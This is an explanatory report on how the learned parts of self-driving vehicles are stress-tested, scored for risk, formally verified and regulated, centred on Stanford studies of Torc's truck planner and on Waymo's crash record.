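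Wang and colleagues could measure that shortfall only because they had run Monte Carlo simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks, including 707 million runs for the south alone. They could run so many because the simulator was simple and the car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a short formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. A commercial driving stack takes far longer to simulate, so its testers will rarely have a reference set to check what a search has missed.

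The same models can also help a car drive. A follow-up paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), reduces the 1,000 refinement steps to one, which makes the model fast enough to use while driving. At each moment, the planner generates several ways the encounter could go wrong, then chooses the actions that keep the car as far as possible from the worst of them. In simulation, it had fewer collisions and delays than the Intelligent Driver Model, although the other car behaved as it had in the training runs.

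### The test of Torc's truck planner

Warner and colleagues were the first to try AST and DiFS on a commercial truck's planner. Torc funded the 2026 study through the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and two other Stanford sources also provided funding. Three of the nine authors, including Jerry Lopez, work for Torc. Of the studies described here, this one has the closest ties to both the center and a company.

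In the scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. The simulator skipped the truck's perception system and gave the planner the nearest vehicle's position with an error added. The planner ranks many possible paths by a hierarchy of rules, then adjusts the chosen path for safety and comfort. Warner and colleagues tested the planner as a black box, without changing its code.

They drew the errors from a bell curve centered on zero, with a spread that grows with distance. Lengthwise, the standard deviation in meters was

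σ = 0.02x + 1

where x is the distance to the other vehicle along the road. For a car 50 meters ahead, σ is 2 meters, so the planner would place the car within 2 meters of its true position about two-thirds of the time. Sideways errors were much smaller, with a standard deviation of little more than 0.2 meters for a car in the next lane.

| | Monte Carlo | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
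| Runs that ended in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision | none found | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Average log-probability of a collision's errors | none found | −2,870 | −1,491 |

The percentages measure how often the search caused a crash, not how often the truck would hit a car that cut in ahead of it. AST's 94.6% means that a program trained to cause crashes nearly always succeeded. To estimate a crash rate, the researchers would have to weight each collision by how likely its errors were, which they didn't do.

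The Monte Carlo result puts only a loose limit on the collision rate. By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or one crash in every 667 cut-ins, under the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues attribute the clean result to "the planner's already high reliability". The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of runs in the same kind of test, so Torc's planner is much better than that model, but 2,000 runs of one scenario can't establish that it is highly reliable in absolute terms.

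Monte Carlo testing used about $31 of computing and found no failures, while the 300 DiFS test runs cost less than $5. These figures exclude tuning and the 1,000 training runs for each method. To tune AST, the researchers first tried 15 combinations of settings, with 300 runs each, and the share of runs that ended in a collision ranged from 3% to 100%. An engineer who picked a poor learning rate might have concluded that AST doesn't work on this planner. Because simulation time was limited, DiFS had only two rounds of training, compared with 5 to 30 for the intersection models, so its yield might improve with more.

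AST found many more collisions than DiFS (about 280 versus nine), but they were less likely. The average log-probabilities differ by about 1,380, and a difference of 7 makes an event roughly a thousand times less likely. The averages don't give an exact ratio, because the collisions may have taken different numbers of time steps. Still, AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, and a typical DiFS collision would have scored higher on AST's own reward than a typical AST one. AST had apparently converged on one way of causing a crash and kept repeating it. The DiFS collisions may be more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix first.

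In four of those nine collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 meters per second squared to avoid the crash, which it could not do. Warner and colleagues counted these four as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. The planner was working from false positions in all nine, so "planner failure" means only that the truck could physically have avoided the crash. Ten more runs were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. Nine collisions are too few to estimate what share of such crashes a better planner could prevent, but engineers can replay the five avoidable ones to look for the decision that went wrong in each.

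### Grouping the failures

Studying hundreds of noise trajectories one at a time is difficult, so Warner and colleagues summarized 300 AST failures with principal component analysis. This method finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large dataset. They grouped these patterns into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a typical noise trajectory, or "eigenfailure". The eigenfailures caused a collision in every scenario tested, including ones similar to the original. An engineer could therefore study three eigenfailures instead of 300 crashes, and rerun those three after each software update.

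The patterns also revealed a fault in the search. A crash required only errors that shifted the car's apparent position to the left, but AST also added errors that shifted it to the right shortly before impact. Engineers who relied on the pattern might look for a sensor problem unrelated to the crash.

The analysis has other limits. The first three components explained only about 40% of the variation in the lengthwise errors. Warner and colleagues concluded that lengthwise errors affect the outcome more than sideways ones, partly because the lengthwise errors varied more from crash to crash, but greater variation alone doesn't show a greater effect. If a crash requires one particular sideways error, that error will vary very little between crashes. And because the researchers analyzed only AST's failures, the three groups may not include the more likely collisions that DiFS found.

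### From the simulator to the road

All the truck results depend on the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues treated the bell curve as a requirement for the perception system instead of measuring Torc's sensors, and argued that a truck whose errors are no larger should be at least as safe as the simulated one. The argument is reasonable for the size of the errors but weaker for their timing. The noise model treats the error at each time step as independent of the one before, so a long run of errors in the same direction is extremely unlikely. A misaligned camera could produce such a run, with each error well within the allowed size. A crash that looks almost impossible under the model might then be fairly likely on a real truck.

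A search may also find crashes that happen only because the simulator is wrong about how vehicles move or what the sensors detect. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) addressed part of this problem in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*. They ran AST in a crude, fast simulator, then used each crash as a starting point for a search in a more detailed one. If the detailed simulator produced no similar crash after several attempts, they rejected the original as an artifact. In three tests, this method took 6% to 34% as many steps in the detailed simulator as running AST there from the start. It also took tens of thousands of steps in the crude simulator, so it saves time only if those steps are much faster.

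Warner and colleagues didn't test whether the failures they found in their detailed simulator also happen with real trucks. A first step could be to compare the errors behind the DiFS collisions with recorded errors from Torc's perception system. If similar sequences turned up in the recordings, fixing the five planner failures would become urgent.

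## Can the learned parts of a self-driving vehicle be certified as safe?

Not in any general way so far. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small neural networks, and a company with a large fleet can count its crashes, but nobody has a method for showing that a camera-based perception system will recognize everything it needs to. It helps to keep four kinds of assurance apart:

- Finding failures, as AST and DiFS do, shows that a system can go wrong and how.
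- Estimating a failure probability shows how often it goes wrong under stated conditions.
- Proving a property rules out one kind of failure for every input in a stated range.
- Certification is a recognized body's decision to accept the system, and it can draw on the other three.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists certification frameworks for learned components among its research aims. Its 2026 overview doesn't name any road vehicle that has been certified with the help of the center's methods. The overview is meant to recruit companies, and such a success would be a strong selling point, so there probably hasn't been one.

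In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Anthony Corso, then executive director of the Center for AI Safety, called black-box testing methods "insufficient" for a formal stamp of approval. Of the nine tools available, only two did more than search for any failure, and only one of those estimated probabilities. Corso was most interested in testing components such as visual perception separately, learning how each one fails, and using that knowledge to judge the whole vehicle.

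### Turning failures into a risk figure

An insurer needs to compare vehicles, and a list of crashes isn't enough for that. From September 2020 to June 2021, the US insurer Allstate sponsored a Stanford project on the problem. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting procedure, which starts with risky scenarios and ends with a single number.

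The researchers compared the Intelligent Driver Model with a similar formula called the Princeton model and with their own planner, which looks a short way ahead and replans at every step. None of the three was a commercial driving stack. Each drove through six scenarios in a simple two-dimensional simulator, including a crosswalk, a highway merge and a left turn at a T-intersection.

The perception errors came from a learned model. The researchers ran the simulation many times, recorded the gap between the true and perceived traffic situation, and trained a neural network to estimate how likely each error was:

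η(x, s) = π₁(s) N(x | μ₁(s), Σ₁(s)) + … + π_K(s) N(x | μ_K(s), Σ_K(s))

Here x is the error and s is the true situation. Each N is a bell curve, and the network sets its center μ, spread Σ and weight π. Errors can therefore grow when, say, a pedestrian is far away. AST then used η to search for likely errors that caused crashes.

With a real perception system, this approach could replace an assumed error model with a measured one. In this study, the researchers drew the errors from bell curves they had chosen, so the network could only reproduce their assumptions. Those assumptions were harsh, with position errors in three scenarios having a spread of at least 3 meters in every direction, many times the sideways errors in the later test of Torc's planner.

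The researchers measured a crash's severity by the closing speed at impact and summarized those speeds with two measures from finance. Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest speed exceeded by no more than a fraction α of crashes, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average speed of the fastest fraction α of crashes. If ten crashes happen at 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 10 meters per second, and α is 20%, VaR is 8 meters per second and CVaR is 9.5.

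The final risk score combines these two measures with the mean and worst speeds and three results of the search: the share of runs that failed, how soon the first failure appeared, and the probability of the most likely failure. The researchers plotted all seven on a radar chart and used the area as the score. Users can give each measure a different weight.

| All six scenarios | Intelligent Driver Model | Princeton model | Researchers' planner |
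|---|---|---|---|
| Search runs that ended in a collision | 87.7% | 71.6% | 33.1% |
| Mean closing speed (simulator units) | 1.05 | 0.93 | 2.46 |
| CVaR of closing speed | 1.39 | 1.17 | 4.06 |
| Risk, with search results weighted tenfold | 74.3 | 48.5 | 39.0 |
| Risk, with equal weights | 13.2 | 10.1 | 22.9 |

The researchers' planner is the safest of the three under one weighting and the riskiest under the other. It crashed least often, but its collisions were the hardest, possibly because it had no limit on acceleration. The researchers left it untuned to illustrate this trade-off. They present adjustable weights as a strength, but the weights are also a hazard for regulators and insurers, because anyone who sets them after seeing the results can choose which planner ranks as safest.

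The risk score also depends on how good the search is. In the highway-stopping scenario, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in about 2% of runs with randomly drawn errors and in 100% of runs with the fully trained search. The risk score used the 100% figure, so improving the search would raise the score of a car that hadn't changed. The likelihood measure is also a problem because some of its values are above 1, which means they are probability densities and change with the units of measurement.

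An insurer would rather know the expected cost per mile, which requires an actual failure probability. Importance sampling can provide one by correcting for the search's bias:

P(fail) ≈ (1/N) Σ 1[fail] · p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is how likely a set of disturbances is in normal driving, and q(x) is how likely the search made it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 runs crash, all with disturbances that the search made 100 times more likely than they are in normal driving. Each crash then counts as one-hundredth of a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 0.3 in 1,000, or 0.03%. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to estimate crash probabilities for an entire driving system, including its learned perception. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well p(x) models normal traffic.

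Allstate's money probably came through the center. The report carries the center's name, and its appendix calls the work a "flagship research project", the term an early center brochure used for projects that Core members help define. But the report doesn't describe the funding route, and Allstate isn't on the 2026 list of sponsors. The company also had an earlier link to Kochenderfer, who was to lead a three-year project for it, according to Insurance Journal (2016).

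In a follow-up, *An Efficient Framework for Modular Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment (MAVRA)*, Moss (2022) tested a setup closer to real vehicles. These preliminary tests used two neural networks that steer from camera images in CARLA, a three-dimensional simulator. Moss disturbed the images with static and overexposure, so the tests did include learned perception.

### What a neural-network verifier proves

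A neural-network verifier takes a trained network, a range of inputs and a requirement for the output, then searches the range for an input that breaks the requirement. It may find such a counterexample or prove that none exists.

A toy network shows how this works. Suppose it sets a car's braking strength b from the distance d to an obstacle, in meters:

b = max(0, 40 − d) − max(0, 20 − d)

The requirement is that b must be at least 10 for every distance from 0 to 30 meters. Each max(0, ·) is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The verifier considers which ReLUs are positive:

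- Up to 20 meters, both are positive, and b = (40 − d) − (20 − d) = 20.
- From 20 to 30 meters, only the first is positive, and b = 40 − d, which is at least 10.

No other combination can occur in this range, so the requirement holds for every distance in it. Testing could not show this, because the range contains infinitely many distances. If the range went up to 31 meters, the verifier would return d = 31 as a counterexample, because b would be 9.

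A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so one with 300 has up to about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of that work. Its verifier first treats a ReLU's input and output as two separate numbers that don't have to match the ReLU function. It then corrects the mismatches step by step with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when these corrections don't produce an answer. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially.

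Researchers including Kochenderfer, Barrett and Dill applied Reluplex to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network would always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never do so if it was close and on a collision course. This is one of the best-known results from the center's faculty, though it was published before the earliest record of the center.

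The proof covers only the network. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network can give the output proven correct for that distance, which may be wrong for the actual distance.

### Why cameras are harder

The ACAS Xu networks take a few numbers describing the courses and speeds of two aircraft. A single color image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers, and the networks that process such images are usually far larger than 300 ReLUs. Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and eight teams entered an annual competition for them in 2025. But *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still describes neural-network verification as "an open problem".

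Even with faster verifiers, a second problem would remain. A condition like "the other aircraft is more than a certain distance away" can be written as a range of numbers, but nobody can write down which combinations of 6.2 million pixel values show a pedestrian. A formula that did so would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car wouldn't need a learned one.

Verifiers can check a weaker property called local robustness. Given one image x that the network labels correctly, every image x′ close to it must get the same label:

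if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then label(x′) = label(x)

Such a proof protects against faint noise, but it doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step to the left, because moving a dark coat across a bright wall changes some pixels by far more than any practical ε. A thousand such proofs would cover only small changes to a thousand images, and an image of the next pedestrian would almost certainly fall outside them all.

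Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) explain in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a precise requirement, all of which are hard to provide for driving. In rush-hour traffic, engineers may not be able to list the variables that matter. To be cautious, they could assume that other road users might do almost anything, but the verifier would then report many crashes that would never happen, such as those caused by a driver swerving head-on at the last moment. Models of human drivers learned from data allow a narrower range of behavior, but their accuracy depends on the data and on the features the designer chose.

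One proposed solution is to specify what the whole vehicle must do instead of what the perception network must do. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state formally without referring to pixels. The vehicle's designers would also identify assumptions under which the requirement is guaranteed to hold, and the vehicle would check while driving that those assumptions still hold.

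This division is sensible, but it doesn't remove the perception problem. A proof that the planner keeps its distance might assume that the perception system reports every nearby object within a meter of its true position. The vehicle can't check this assumption directly, because it has no independent record of what is there. It can compare the camera and lidar data, or look for signs that the camera images contain something unfamiliar.

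### Detecting unfamiliar images

A typical out-of-distribution detector scores each image by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Marco Pavone's group at Stanford has studied scenes in which each object is familiar but the combination isn't. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi, Pavone and colleagues gave a language model a description of the objects in view and asked whether anything might mislead the vehicle. Their examples included a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. Language models can be too slow for a moving vehicle, so the group later added a fast first check that compares each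 scene with stored examples of normal driving. When this check raises an alarm, the slower model chooses a fallback, such as pulling over, while the planner makes sure the vehicle can still carry it out.

Torc has a less urgent use in mind. Jerry Lopez told FleetOwner that the company wants to compare road images with its training set to find what is missing, such as a Joshua tree, a tumbleweed or one of those billboards. Engineers would then add similar images and retrain the perception system.

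The difference matters because false alarms are much more disruptive on the road. Suppose a camera takes 10 images a second, one in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of those with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In an hour it would raise about three correct alarms and 360 false ones. Engineers collecting training data could sort through them, but a truck that pulled over each time could not complete its trip to Laredo. Lopez did not give the detection or false-alarm rate for Torc's images, so it is unclear which use the detector would be good enough for.

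Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some dangers, because a perception system can fail to see an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street. It would also flag harmless things, such as a strange billboard that a truck can safely pass.

### What the road record adds

Fleet data avoid many of these problems because they involve real sensors, traffic and people. Waymo estimates that its driverless cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). That is an 82% reduction (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). Together, the figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026.

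The human figure is an estimate that depends on which drivers, roads and crashes the company counts, so an independent study is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), so a company planning to enter a new city can't assume it will match the average.

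Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate. No simulation could have established this, because simulated crash rates depend on assumptions about traffic and sensor errors. But the evidence covers the whole service, including its maps, lidar and choice of roads, so it doesn't show how safe the learned parts are on their own. It also can't be applied to Torc, whose trucks use different software on different roads.

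Crash counts also miss some failures. If a driverless car enters a freeway section closed for construction and leaves without hitting anyone, the injury-crash count does not change, even though driving among road workers is dangerous.

Simulation is the better place to prepare for cases such as road closures. Engineers can simulate a closure, move the cones, put a worker behind a truck and test each software fix before any car encounters a real one. They can do this even for a new vehicle with no road record. But they have to think of the closure first, while a large fleet will eventually encounter one even if nobody thought to simulate it.

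### What rules and standards ask for

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration doesn't approve vehicles before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. No federal standard tests an automated driving system as a whole. Texas, where Torc plans to launch, passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorization for driverless commercial vehicles. However, applicants get it largely by submitting their own statements, for instance that the vehicle can obey traffic laws and come to a safe stop if its system fails.

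The European Union does require approval in advance. Under its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, authorities examine the manufacturer's safety management and test results, including how credible its simulations are. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible benchmark. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate through test driving alone, so in practice it has to rely on other evidence.

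Voluntary standards describe what that evidence might look like. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera system misreading a scene. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training data and monitoring after release. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. None of them requires a mathematical proof about a neural network or sets a single passing score for one.

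The center's methods fit most naturally into a safety case. Stress tests could support a claim about the planner, and a detector with measured error rates could support a claim about unfamiliar images. An assessor would still have to ask where the assumptions behind this evidence came from, including the error model used in the tests of Torc's planner.
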